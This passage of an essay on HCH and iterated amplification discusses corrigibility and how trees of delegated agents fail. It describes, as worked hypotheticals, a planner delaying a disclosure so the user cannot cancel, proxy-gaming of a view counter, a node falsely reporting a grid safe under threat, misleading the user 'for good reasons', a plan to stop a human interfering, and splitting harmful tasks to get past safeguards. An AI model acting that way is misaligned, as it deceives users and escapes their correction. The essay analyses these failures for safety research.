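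- On questions that require facts from several documents, giving agents the means to look up evidence cut failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, and correct minority answers were lost more often.
- Groups made up of a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed groups, but failed to recover from errors more often. Pitre and colleagues suggest that identical agents coordinate easily but have the same blind spots.

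The second result supports Shah's view that copies find it easier to work together, but it also fits the case of implicature, where every copy of Hugh made the same mistake.

These groups were panels rather than trees, though, and every agent received the whole question rather than a fragment. The large effect of looking things up also doesn't quite measure information lost between agents, because the documents contained facts that the models might never have known. A node in HCH may instead lack something that its parent knows but didn't think to mention. The models were also openly available, and some were small. All were well behind the best models of late 2026.

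Dividing the work may not be worthwhile even when communication goes well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams, at much lower cost. That is a reason for an ordinary user not to use a team, but it matters less for questions that no single person could answer.

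### Proofs with tens of millions of lines

In 2026, teams of agents completed some very large projects translating known mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains why this is so laborious. Proofs written for people skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, whereas Lean needs every step, and only a small fraction of mathematics was already available in it.

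Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes the platform that coordinated the work. The platform keeps a single tree of mathematical statements, linked by Lean proofs, and agents can work on different statements in parallel. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing proofs.

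A still larger project followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

So agents can cooperate on an enormous task when each piece is a Lean statement. The statement contains or points to every definition it depends on, so an agent working on it doesn't have to guess what someone else meant. No one has to trust the agent either, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. Lean also checks that the pieces fit together, so the root has a rule for combining answers, which the translator of French lacked. A logical slip like the one that survived to the end of the 41-person relay would have shown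 up as soon as somebody tried to prove the program correct.

The tree can also be very deep. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports on FormaTheoria, a separate project that formalised four theorems on the way to the classification. One of its proofs involved 30,298 statements and had a longest dependency chain of 458 levels. The project's longest run lasted more than nine days and required hundreds of context compressions, in which the system shortens its record of the work so far so that it can continue. Each compression is rather like a relay player taking over a document from a stranger, except that a finished Lean proof remains correct even if the notes about it are bad.

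The agents were neither people with a few minutes each nor isolated copies. They could build on a growing library of finished results, whereas the branches of Vaniver's tree shared nothing. More importantly, human mathematicians had already found the proofs, over decades in which some of them spent years on a single part. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial plan, shown in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. Much of the hardest work of dividing the problem was therefore done in advance. The team did find a problem in one published argument and had to use a different route, so the work wasn't all transcription, but it was still much easier than having a tree discover the classification from nothing.

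Lean also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If an agent defines a group wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong thing. FormaTheoria therefore had a review stage as well as the proof checker, and passed doubtful cases to people. A mathematician can check that Fermat's Last Theorem is stated correctly by reading one short statement and the definitions behind it. A request to increase YouTube's revenue has no such statement, so somebody in the tree has to work out what the request means before there is anything to check.

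## Asking what the user wants, then what achieves it

Christiano uses meta-execution to show how harmless steps can add up to something harmful. In meta-execution, many nodes each handle one piece of a question so that nobody has to take in the whole. One node answers "What does the user want?" with a description of the user's values. Another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" and the tree acts on the reply. Neither question looks dangerous, and working out what a request means often starts with the first, but Christiano regards the result as incorrigible.

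Suppose Ines asks the tree what to do with her savings. The first node concludes that she wants the largest possible pension, but there is a 20 per cent chance that she would rather keep the money within reach because her mother is ill. The second node can lock the savings in a pension fund, leave them in the bank, or ask Ines before deciding. Suppose also that locking the money away is worth 10 if she wants the pension and −30 if she doesn't, that leaving it in the bank is worth 4 either way, and that asking first reduces the value of the result by 1.

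| What the second node knows | Lock it away | Leave it in the bank | Ask Ines first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the description of her values | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| The description has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The same, and that Ines knows whether it is wrong | 2 | 4 | 7.8 |

A node that has only the description treats it as the goal, so it considers talking to Ines a waste of time and locks the money away. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai had assumed the description would include some uncertainty, because leaving that out seemed too obvious a mistake. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough. The node must also know that the values are the user's own, or it has no reason to think the user can resolve the uncertainty. The node in the middle row lacks that knowledge, so it acts cautiously but still doesn't ask.

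Failing to ask is careless, but the same procedure can also work against Ines. Suppose she could cancel within 30 days, and the second node expects a 20 per cent chance that she would if she knew about it. By the description, telling her promptly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, while telling her after the deadline is worth the full 10. The highest-scoring plan delays telling her because she might otherwise correct it. Saunders made the general point in the same discussion that a system pursuing an approximation of someone's values can do better by that approximation if the person doesn't find out.

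Hugh would refuse if he saw that this was the plan, but he might only be comparing two dates for a letter, with a score beside each.

Saunders wondered whether a better model of the user, or milder optimisation, would make the second question safe. Christiano thought neither would make it reliably corrigible and called it "just not a good question to be asking". He accepted the same two steps as a way of predicting which action the user would judge best, but they become a problem when the tree uses them to decide what to do.

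### Counting half a million views three times

The description of what Ines wanted may have been wrong from the start. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the agents who tried to raise YouTube's revenue knew what their operator wanted, but that knowledge didn't reach the agents who needed it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the root wants more revenue and a node sensibly suggests getting more views. A node further down receives only the question "Which plan adds the most views?" and compares two plans by their effect on the view counter. Better recommendations would add 1.0 million real views. A new video player would add only 0.5 million, but it counts each view three times, so the counter would rise by 1.5 million. The node chooses the player. If advertisers pay $2 per thousand real views, YouTube earns an extra $1,000 instead of $2,000.

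A node that searches harder could do even worse. Suppose it examines a hundred plans, and one of them brings 100,000 real views that the counter records a hundred times each. That plan shows 10 million views but earns $200. When a node compares two or three ordinary plans, the one with the highest count will often be the most profitable too. A longer list is more likely to include a plan that wins by inflating the count.

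One extra sentence, "We want views because advertisers pay for them", would probably have prevented this. But the node that suggested views had no particular reason to write it, because it seemed obvious.

### A safer second question

Christiano's remedy for the two-step example is to reword the second question so that it presents the tree's description of the user's values as a best guess and asks what to do given that guess. A node that receives this version is deciding how to help someone, so it can suggest asking them. It can also reject a step that would serve the guess but not the person. In Christiano's example, a node works backwards from a goal and ends up planning to make sure that a meddlesome human can't stop it. The node should recognise that this step is bad, however well it serves the goal.

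The same care is needed at every level of the tree. Christiano said that a consultant should never ask for just the fastest way to make the user some toast, but should ask for the fastest corrigible way, or ask for the pros and cons as well. He wanted consultants to work out those pros and cons while devising the method. That makes sense, because anyone who reviews the plan later sees only the one chosen for speed and has to guess what was sacrificed.

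In Ines's case, the first node could pass on her original words, its best guess about what she wants, and a list of what it doesn't know. The second node could then ask what to do for her next, including what to ask her. Any node that compares plans would report whether Ines would know about each one and whether she could undo it. Someone would then notice that the later date for the letter falls after the cancellation deadline.

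Christiano expected a corrigible tree to need more nodes for the same performance, though he hoped the trained model would need little extra. He wasn't sure a tree could do all its optimising this way, but thought it looked doable. He also said he didn't know exactly what a person at a node should do to be corrigible.

Wei Dai and Saunders both misunderstood the original example, and from this Wei Dai estimated that more than 80 per cent of readers had too. Both were careful readers who had plenty of time and could ask the author what he meant. A consultant with fifteen minutes and a one-sentence question is in a worse position.

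*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects iterated amplification as a dead end but tries to rescue one part of Christiano's programme, the idea of judging plans by what a person would approve of. An agent that wants a good rating later may deceive the person who gives it. If the agent instead checks each plan against what that person would think of it now, a plan to deceive them does badly. The post compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest and wouldn't trick a mentor into admiring their honesty.

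It also points out that an imitation of the supervisor can't judge a plan that involves technology the supervisor has never heard of. In a large tree, the same could be true of every person involved.

### Following rules that nobody understands

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. It has a long tape of symbols and a table of rules. At each step it reads one symbol, replaces it if the rules require it, and moves one place left or right.

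People could do this work. Suppose the tape reads 1011 and each person reads one digit, starting from the right. Anyone who reads a 1 changes it to 0 and asks the next person to continue one place to the left. Anyone who reads a 0 changes it to 1 and stops.

The first two people change a 1 to a 0, and the third changes a 0 to a 1. The tape now reads 1100, which is binary for 12. They have added one to 11, although all three might think they were just swapping symbols. With a longer table, their successors could play chess, or run a program that makes plans for goals nobody in the tree has read.

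In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One winning entry, Eric Langlois's comment on *Prize for probable problems*, applied this idea to meta-execution. Langlois described a tree with one pointer to the contents of a tape and another to the current position. Such a tree can run any program given to it as input. The FAQ likewise notes that a stronger version of HCH, whose nodes can talk directly and share a memory, could run any Turing machine. It presents this as an advantage because the added power removes limits on what the tree can think about.

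Some trees of this kind could clearly run a harmful program. Langlois acknowledged that this doesn't mean a tree of sensible people would, but he suspected that any tree useful enough to answer general questions could run arbitrary programs, and that designers would struggle to prevent it.

His evidence came from software. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* catalogues systems that can run any program, though nobody designed them to. Attackers sometimes exploit this. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker makes a program do something new by chaining together fragments of its own code that were each there for an innocent purpose.

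The comparison with software probably overstates the danger, because Hugh can ask what a task is for instead of carrying out whatever reaches him. But he can't refuse every task whose purpose he doesn't know, because a tree that banned such work could do very little. For example, the person who computed 4⁵ − 4 for the proof about n⁵ − n didn't know why anyone wanted the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's scheme, argued that good people who operate a Turing machine don't make the machine good. He added that letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which departures would do good. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out optimisation that works against the user, but replied that this comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He hopes to combine people in ways that make them more capable without introducing those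 kinds. He thought their real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks to test. The FAQ lists as an open problem whether a tree can safely divide every important task without becoming, in effect, an AI built from "human transistors".

### Searching for a program that works

A decent consultant might run an unknown program while searching for a solution, because searching is a good way to solve problems you don't understand. Langlois thought the consultants in a tree would be tempted to ask what an action would lead to and how good that outcome would be, then repeat this for many actions. Such a search fails if they misjudge some of the outcomes. Searching through programs adds another danger, because the winning program may itself be pursuing a goal.

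Suppose a user wants a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. The consultant has ten years of records but no theory of demand, and proposes trying every possible program, starting with the shortest, and discarding those that don't reproduce the records. The forecast would be an average of the remaining programs' forecasts, with more weight on shorter programs.

This is close to the Solomonoff prior, an ideal method of prediction that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains. The method considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano argued that some of these programs would simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might predict accurately to gain influence and then slant a forecast when it mattered. Ten years of records can't distinguish such a program from one that would never slant a forecast,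 because both match every day in the records.

People dispute this argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that an ideal reasoner who took such manipulators seriously would be right to do so, in which case this was hardly an attack. The author has since moved some way towards Christiano's view.

People could not run a tree anywhere near large enough for an exhaustive search of this kind. The ten-level tree with ten subquestions per node has about 1.1 billion nodes. If each node tested one program, the tree would cover every program of up to 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text and too short for any program that could scheme. Each further level adds only about 3.3 bits, so reaching programs of 1,000 bits would take roughly 300 levels.

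But a search may reach long and complicated programs much sooner if nodes keep the most successful programs and try variations on them. Training a neural network is a search of roughly this sort. Christiano thought that a tree could gain a great deal of ability by searching, and that the hard part was doing so without introducing optimisation that works against the user. A designer could forbid open-ended searches, but then the tree couldn't solve problems that require them. Even then, the tree might search unintentionally, by favouring some messages over others simply because they are persuasive.

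### Handing a purpose down a hundred times

The FAQ raises a more ordinary worry about long chains of delegation. Suppose you ask a well-meaning assistant to make sure things are going as planned, that assistant passes the request to another, and so on. The FAQ concedes that by the hundredth assistant, the default result is an extremely distorted version of what you care about.

If each handover has a 1 per cent chance of distorting the purpose, and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that the purpose survives a hundred handovers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Christiano answers that corrigible assistants repair the damage, because they are cautious about whether they have understood and check with whoever gave them the task. If each assistant who inherits a distorted purpose has an even chance of correcting it, the proportion of distorted purposes settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or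 about 2 per cent, however long the chain is.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible, because an agent that wants its own mistakes fixed will also try to build successors that have fewer of them. He compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path. He calls the starting points from which this works a broad basin of attraction.

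He accepts that a large enough change could take a system out of the ravine. In the chain of assistants, the dangerous distortion would be one that makes an assistant stop checking. Suppose one distortion in twenty does this and nobody further down corrects it. About 5 per cent of purposes would then be beyond repair after a hundred handovers, and about 39 per cent after a thousand. A short chain can therefore tolerate some lapses in checking, but a very long one needs assistants that almost never stop checking.

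Wei Dai doubted that the habit of checking would survive at all once the work was divided, because knowing how to be helpful may be as hard to put into words as the translator's knowledge of French. Christiano gave Wei Dai $5,000, half the prize money, for that post and the discussion around it.

Someone might also check in good faith and still miss the problem. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares building a corrigible AI to building a cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. You can fix every leak you find, but eventually the tests stop producing failures to learn from, and they still haven't shown how the ship would handle a storm after ten years at sea. You need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to prepare for that. The post argues that a helpful AI wouldn't remove this difficulty. It could report the flaws it noticed in itself, but,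 like its designers, it would mostly be guessing about how it might change in conditions it had never encountered.

The post is about trained AI systems that learn and modify themselves, which copies of Hugh don't do. Part of the argument still applies to HCH, because no real Hugh has ever worked a hundred levels down in a tree, so nobody has seen how he behaves there. He can ask about anything that seems odd to him, but nothing seemed odd to the node that chose the video player.

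In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that if a useful concept of corrigibility exists, nobody has pinned it down yet. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if corrigibility weren't robust, or if AI systems couldn't learn it safely.

### Good sense isn't enough

Christiano's most important concession was that, in the two-step example, the people in the tree would need more than good sense. They would have to understand which kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible, and avoid introducing them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably manage this today, but he expected it to go well mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

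This seems right, and it changes how useful a perfect imitation of Hugh would be. A kind and intelligent Hugh who has never thought about the problem will ask which action is best according to a list of values, and so will all his copies. People can also exploit this weakness. Recent research has found that splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless can sometimes get it past an AI system's safeguards.

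Some of the missing theory now exists for single agents with precisely defined goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five scores, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. The scores have a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves guarantees that extend to agents that create other agents, even if the agents have learned the scores slightly wrongly. In a system like this, the plan to keep Ines in the dark would lose on truthfulness, regardless of how the pensions compared.

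*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes an existing goal and constructs a new one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates. The new goal rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected any updates, so the agent loses no reward by accepting a correction. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the new goal in their instructions.

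Both methods keep deference and the task in the same calculation, which is what Christiano wanted from the question about toast. But they need someone to define the scores or goals in advance, and Hugh has only an English sentence and a few minutes. He would need rules about which questions he may ask. Langlois doubted that anyone could write such rules precisely, or that writing them would be easier than writing safe rules for an ordinary computer. He saw little reason to build the tree if it wasn't easier.

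## A subquestion that turns a person against the task

The people who counted views three times, or timed a letter so that Ines would miss her deadline, were still trying to help. David Udell, who wrote about HCH as a PhD student in philosophy, uses the term "adversarial questions" for questions that lead the person at a node to change their goals so much that they no longer answer in good faith. Christiano's broader term, "attack", covers any input that makes someone stop cooperating, whether or not anybody designed it to.

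In one of Udell's examples, a researcher somewhere in the tree checks a formal model for unforeseen bad consequences by running an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. It returns a valid proof that, unless he acts in a certain way, many copies of him will come into existence, live his life up to this moment, and then be tortured forever. He can't find a mistake in the reasoning or the assumptions. Udell expects him to comply unless he is "very, horrifically brave".

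Suppose the subquestion was "Does our model of the power grid allow any dangerous failures?" and the threat applies unless the researcher answers no. He writes, "No. I ran the prover for three hours and found nothing to worry about." His parent has nine other replies to read and spends a few seconds on this one. It is in Hugh's usual style and gives the answer the parent was hoping for, so the parent reports that the grid is safe.

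A suspicious parent could ask to see the researcher's working, but the researcher can edit it first, and he knows what will satisfy the parent because they are the same person. If the parent insists on the prover's full output, he will read the threat too. Sending the subquestion to a different copy doesn't help either, since that copy will probably run the same prover on the same model.

The story needs an unusual proof. As with the Lean proofs, validity guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A theorem prover can't establish that anyone is able and willing to torture copies of Hugh, so the assumptions have to imply it, and Hugh could decide that the model is wrong. He could also resolve in advance never to give in to threats, so that nobody would have a reason to make them. But he might have adopted each assumption for a good reason. He also knows that he is a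 copy, so further copies would seem less far-fetched to him than to the real Hugh.

### What might turn a careful person

Udell compares Hugh to a model trained to find bone tumours in X-rays. If every training image came from one hospital's machine and had the same tint, the model might be relying on the tint. It would then fail at another hospital, and anyone who knew its weakness could alter the colours to get a chosen diagnosis. Similarly, Hugh's good behaviour has been observed only on the sorts of question that people normally meet, and a huge tree will contain many other sorts.

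Ideological arguments are the one kind of adversarial question that certainly exists. Manifestos have persuaded many people to give up their goals and devote themselves to new ones. Udell still doesn't think this problem is insoluble for HCH. The designers can choose a level-headed person, warn him about attempts to change his values, and have him work in a serious research frame of mind. Converting someone is also much harder in a 280-character tweet than in a book, though Udell doesn't rule it out. A commenter replied that the first 280 characters needn't complete the conversion, because they only have to make the reader ask a question that continues it.

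Credible threats worry Udell more, because they might sway someone who is intelligent, calm and forewarned. As far as Udell knows, nobody has met a convincing threat of the kind in the theorem-prover story, so such threats can't be common among the ideas people have already explored. But Udell thinks there may well be one somewhere among all possible questions.

Udell's most general category is text that no person would think of writing but that an unrestricted search might find. Nearly all short strings of text are nonsense, and most of the rest express ideas that nobody has ever had. Udell suspects that some strings could change a reader's goals, perhaps without meaning anything, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. Human brains didn't evolve to be secure, and it's very unlikely that people have already come across the most powerful inputs.

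That is a good argument that such strings exist, but it doesn't show that a tree is likely to encounter one. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 280 characters. Even if 10³⁰⁰ of them could turn Hugh against the task, that would be fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰, and a tree with a billion nodes, each reading a random string, would have practically no chance of finding one. The danger depends on whether something steers the tree towards such strings.

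### Finding one by accident

Udell compares reading library books at random with reading the same number of books recommended by someone who wants to convert you. The recommended books are much more likely to convert you. Similarly, a node might come across an adversarial question by chance during its research, or a process inside the tree might be working to produce one. Udell considers the second case much more worrying. Such a process could arise from the kind of search proposed for forecasting electricity demand, if the program that the search selected had a goal of its own.

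The theorem prover falls somewhere in between. It has no goal that involves Hugh, but he asked it for consequences that nobody had foreseen. The more consequences it examines, the more likely it is to find a very strange one, just as a longer list of plans was more likely to include one that inflated YouTube's view count.

Christiano has guessed how rare accidental attacks might be. He imagined showing randomly chosen questions to a thoughtful researcher who had heard about all the known dangers. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million such questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. He also thought people could test the smaller number directly by paying a team to write questions and look for attacks.

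The ten-level tree has 1.1 billion nodes, so it would involve eleven times as many questions as Christiano was comfortable with. Even if a test of 100 million questions found no attacks, it would rule out only rates above about three in 100 million at 95 per cent confidence, and at that rate the tree would contain about 33 attacks. This calculation assumes that the tree's questions resemble the test questions, which seems optimistic for research that nobody has done before.

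One of Udell's commenters was less worried about people encountering adversarial questions by chance. Inputs that fool an image classifier are almost impossible to eliminate, but they hardly matter unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. The commenter thought it more useful to ask which messages people would naturally pass on and reinforce. Udell agreed that adversarial questions would be less of an issue if the tree didn't create its own adversaries.

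*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* gives another reason for optimism. In iterated amplification based on imitation, the model asking the questions has an incentive to avoid those likely to make its copies fail. That should help when the asker can recognise a dangerous question, but it wouldn't have helped the parent who asked about the power grid, because that question was ordinary until the prover returned its proof.

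### A message planted from outside

Even a tree that creates no adversaries may face them from outside. Another commenter pointed out that a rival with its own AI could search for a message that looks innocent but leads some node to produce an adversarial question later. This attack could work even if the people in the tree avoided every dangerous kind of search, because the rival would already have done the searching.

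Suppose the question about the power grid comes with a long technical report from a supplier. One sentence in it describes how the supplier's computers would respond to certain events. The nodes that read the report find nothing wrong with it, and neither would anyone else who inspected it for threats. Much later, a node turns that sentence into an assumption in the formal model, and the prover needs that assumption to derive the threat.

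Udell replied that the paper assumed no adversary with AI help yet had access to the tree. It was meant to deal only with inputs the tree might encounter in its own research. That assumption would be hard to satisfy in 2026, when anyone can use AI to write a document the tree might read. Keeping all outside documents away from the tree would be safer, but it would rule out the dictionaries and translators that Christiano hoped would make up for lost knowledge.

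### Asking several copies

Copies can also fail by chance. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. His remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is to combine people who sometimes fail into a group that fails less often. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the aim as starting with agents that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time and getting as close to certainty as you like.

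Majority voting shows how this could work. If each of three copies is independently right with probability p, at least two of them are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

When p is 0.8, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the group is right 89.6 per cent of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2 per cent of the time.

Taking a majority vote helps far more when lapses are rare. If each of three copies fails with a small probability ε, the majority fails with probability about 3ε², so a failure rate of one in a million becomes three in a trillion. Having three copies answer every question in the ten-level tree would cut the expected number of bad answers from about 1,100 to about 0.003.

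Christiano's own scheme is more complicated, because three sensible people may each give a different good answer to a hard question. Three copies talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal they approve of. The group then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. This beats picking any proposal at random as long as well-meaning copies are at all better than chance at recognising good proposals. The discussion leaves each copy less time to think. The members also need similar abilities, since a much cleverer traitor could manipulate the others, but copies of Hugh are as evenly matched as people can be.

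All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose instead that Hugh is right 80 per cent of the time because the other 20 per cent of questions turn him against the task. Those questions would turn every copy against it, so three copies, or a thousand, would still be right only 80 per cent of the time.

| Questions that turn every copy | One copy is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large group |
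|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 per cent | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | Nearly 90% |
| 20 per cent | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, half of the failures come from questions that turn everyone against the task. The other half are independent, and voting removes only those.

Taking a majority vote among copies of a consultant can even make failure more likely. If a question has a 60 per cent chance of turning each copy against the task, a majority of three fails 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five 68 per cent. A commenter on Christiano's scheme noticed this problem. Repetition helps only on questions that each copy is more likely than not to answer properly, so a good average across all questions isn't enough.

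Voting also gives the parent false confidence. Suppose three copies, each right 80 per cent of the time, give the same answer to the question about the power grid, and either answer seemed equally likely beforehand. That answer would be right 98.5 per cent of the time if the copies failed independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they always failed together. The parent can't tell from the answers which case applies.

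Christiano recognised that extra copies don't help against attacks, so he treats attacks as a separate problem, called security amplification, in which the group has to be harder to attack than any of its members. His main idea is to divide up questions so that nobody has to read the whole of a dangerous message.

Using different people might help more than extra copies. Pitre and colleagues' mixed groups of models were better at recovering from errors. One of Udell's commenters suggested that the H in HCH should stand for a "human process", such as a team of researchers with software and outside advisers. Udell thought a team with its own rules might resist dangerous ideas better, but hadn't worked through the case. A mixed team could still share a weakness, since a threat that frightens one careful person may well frighten another.

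### Misleading the user for good reasons

The commenter who suggested a team had a deeper objection, that Hugh might mislead the person who asked even if his values hadn't changed. Suppose he is asked for the capital of France but knows that the world will end unless he writes "42". A decent person would write "42", and so would a faithful copy of that person.

The commenter argued that copying someone preserves their values but not their immediate goals, which also depend on what they are able to do. Someone who wouldn't do something today might do it with a trillion dollars. Similarly, Hugh might never mislead a colleague in ordinary life, but he might do so inside a vast tree if he believed the stakes were high enough and there was no time to explain. Or the copies of him in the tree might conclude that a different question was a thousand times more important than the user's, and answer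 that instead.

Udell replied that it would be fine to build a "meek, slavish" research assistant that works on whatever people ask, even if they ask the wrong questions. The commenter agreed, but hadn't seen an argument that imitating Hugh would produce one. The case for trusting the system was that it does what Hugh would do. If Hugh would sometimes abandon the task, an assistant that never does isn't imitating him, and its designers need another reason to trust it. Blocking answers that stray from the question wouldn't be enough either, because if Hugh believed that only "42" could save the world, he would look for another way to get the message out.

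Christiano's standard of corrigibility partly answers this, since a corrigible Hugh keeps the user informed and in control. He would write "Paris", explain the danger and let the user decide. The "42" example works only because it leaves no room for an explanation. But a consultant with fifteen minutes and a limit on the length of his answer might have no room either, and he often won't know who the user is. So designers need someone who would stay honest even when he believed a lie would do more good.

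### How far text can move people

Research on AI persuasion offers some evidence of how easily text changes minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss political questions with AI systems or human persuaders. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy at first, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

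AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and about 50 words a reply, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at telling when a persuader made things up.

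That is fairly reassuring about one-sentence subquestions, which can't contain many claims, but less so about long, dense documents, because a consultant who has to read one and answer within minutes won't have time to check many of its claims.

A subquestion is also more like a single message than a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversation was more persuasive than a single message, by 2.94 points (41 per cent) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52 per cent) with GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that a single message moved people by about seven points, so a persuader who can't reply is weaker but still effective.

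Effects are much smaller when the persuasion is brief and hidden in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point with the hidden persuasion and 21 with the open conversation.

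One reason is that four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even for people who received at least one hidden argument because of the experiment. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in the stealth group, compared with 212 in the open group. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. People also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

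Even the large effects mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters for elections, but it helps little in a tree, where a consultant can do damage if they stay persuaded just long enough to send an answer.

Text can also change what people do in the short term. In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked to an AI about giving gave 21 pence more on average than those who chatted about something else. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

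None of these studies shows that a short text can turn a careful person against their own work. Changing your mind about a benefit payment, or giving away part of a small bonus, is far less drastic than sabotaging colleagues. The participants were also ordinary volunteers, whereas Hugh would be chosen for good judgement and warned about manipulation. So the evidence on brief ideological messages mostly supports Udell's optimism.

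These studies are much weaker evidence about threats and strange strings, because they measure the average effect of ordinary arguments, not of the worst message among billions. The persuaders also had only one attempt at each conversation. No experiment has let a persuader show someone a message, watch the response, erase the person's memory of it and try another, but an adversary with a copy of Hugh could do this as many times as it took.

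## A message passed up the tree because it persuades

Even without an adversary, a tree can select for persuasive messages, because parents have to choose what to pass on. Wentworth, who compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, imagined a node far down the tree that ignores its task and replies that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something. If its argument is convincing enough, each parent passes the message up the tree, whether or not it is true.

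Suppose a city asks how to prepare for heat waves, and a Hugh seven levels down has to count the bus shelters that have shade. He finds an old engineering report and replies, "Forget the shelters. The city urgently needs to know that its main substation will fail above 41 degrees." The Hugh above him has no time to check. But even a one-in-fifty chance of a blackout matters more than bus shelters, and passing the warning on takes one sentence, so if he is conscientious he sends it up. The next Hugh has an extra reason to believe it, because a copy he trusts thought it worth sending, though that copy knew no more than he does.

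Everyone here is still trying to help, unlike someone whom a subquestion has turned against the task. Wentworth argues that good intentions don't prevent selection for persuasiveness. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and when several reach the same parent, the more persuasive ones tend to get through.

The ten-level tree with ten subquestions per node has a billion nodes at the bottom. If each of these wrote one message and every parent forwarded the most persuasive of the ten it received, the root would receive the most persuasive of a billion, although no one compared more than ten. If persuasiveness followed a bell curve, that message would be about six standard deviations above average.

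Choosing the most persuasive message could also favour accuracy. If persuasiveness and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, the winning message would on average be three standard deviations more accurate than a typical one. If they were unrelated, we would expect it to be no more accurate than average. Parents with good judgement should choose more accurate messages than that, but a correlation found among ordinary messages may not hold for the most persuasive ones. In the same way, the view counter stopped being a good guide once somebody searched for the plan with the highest count.

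Ordinary habits could make the problem worse. Wentworth expects people in HCH to reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, as people do elsewhere, and to blame mistakes on other parts of the tree. An answer that omits this evidence sounds more convincing, so parents are more likely to pass it on.

### How a rare message takes over

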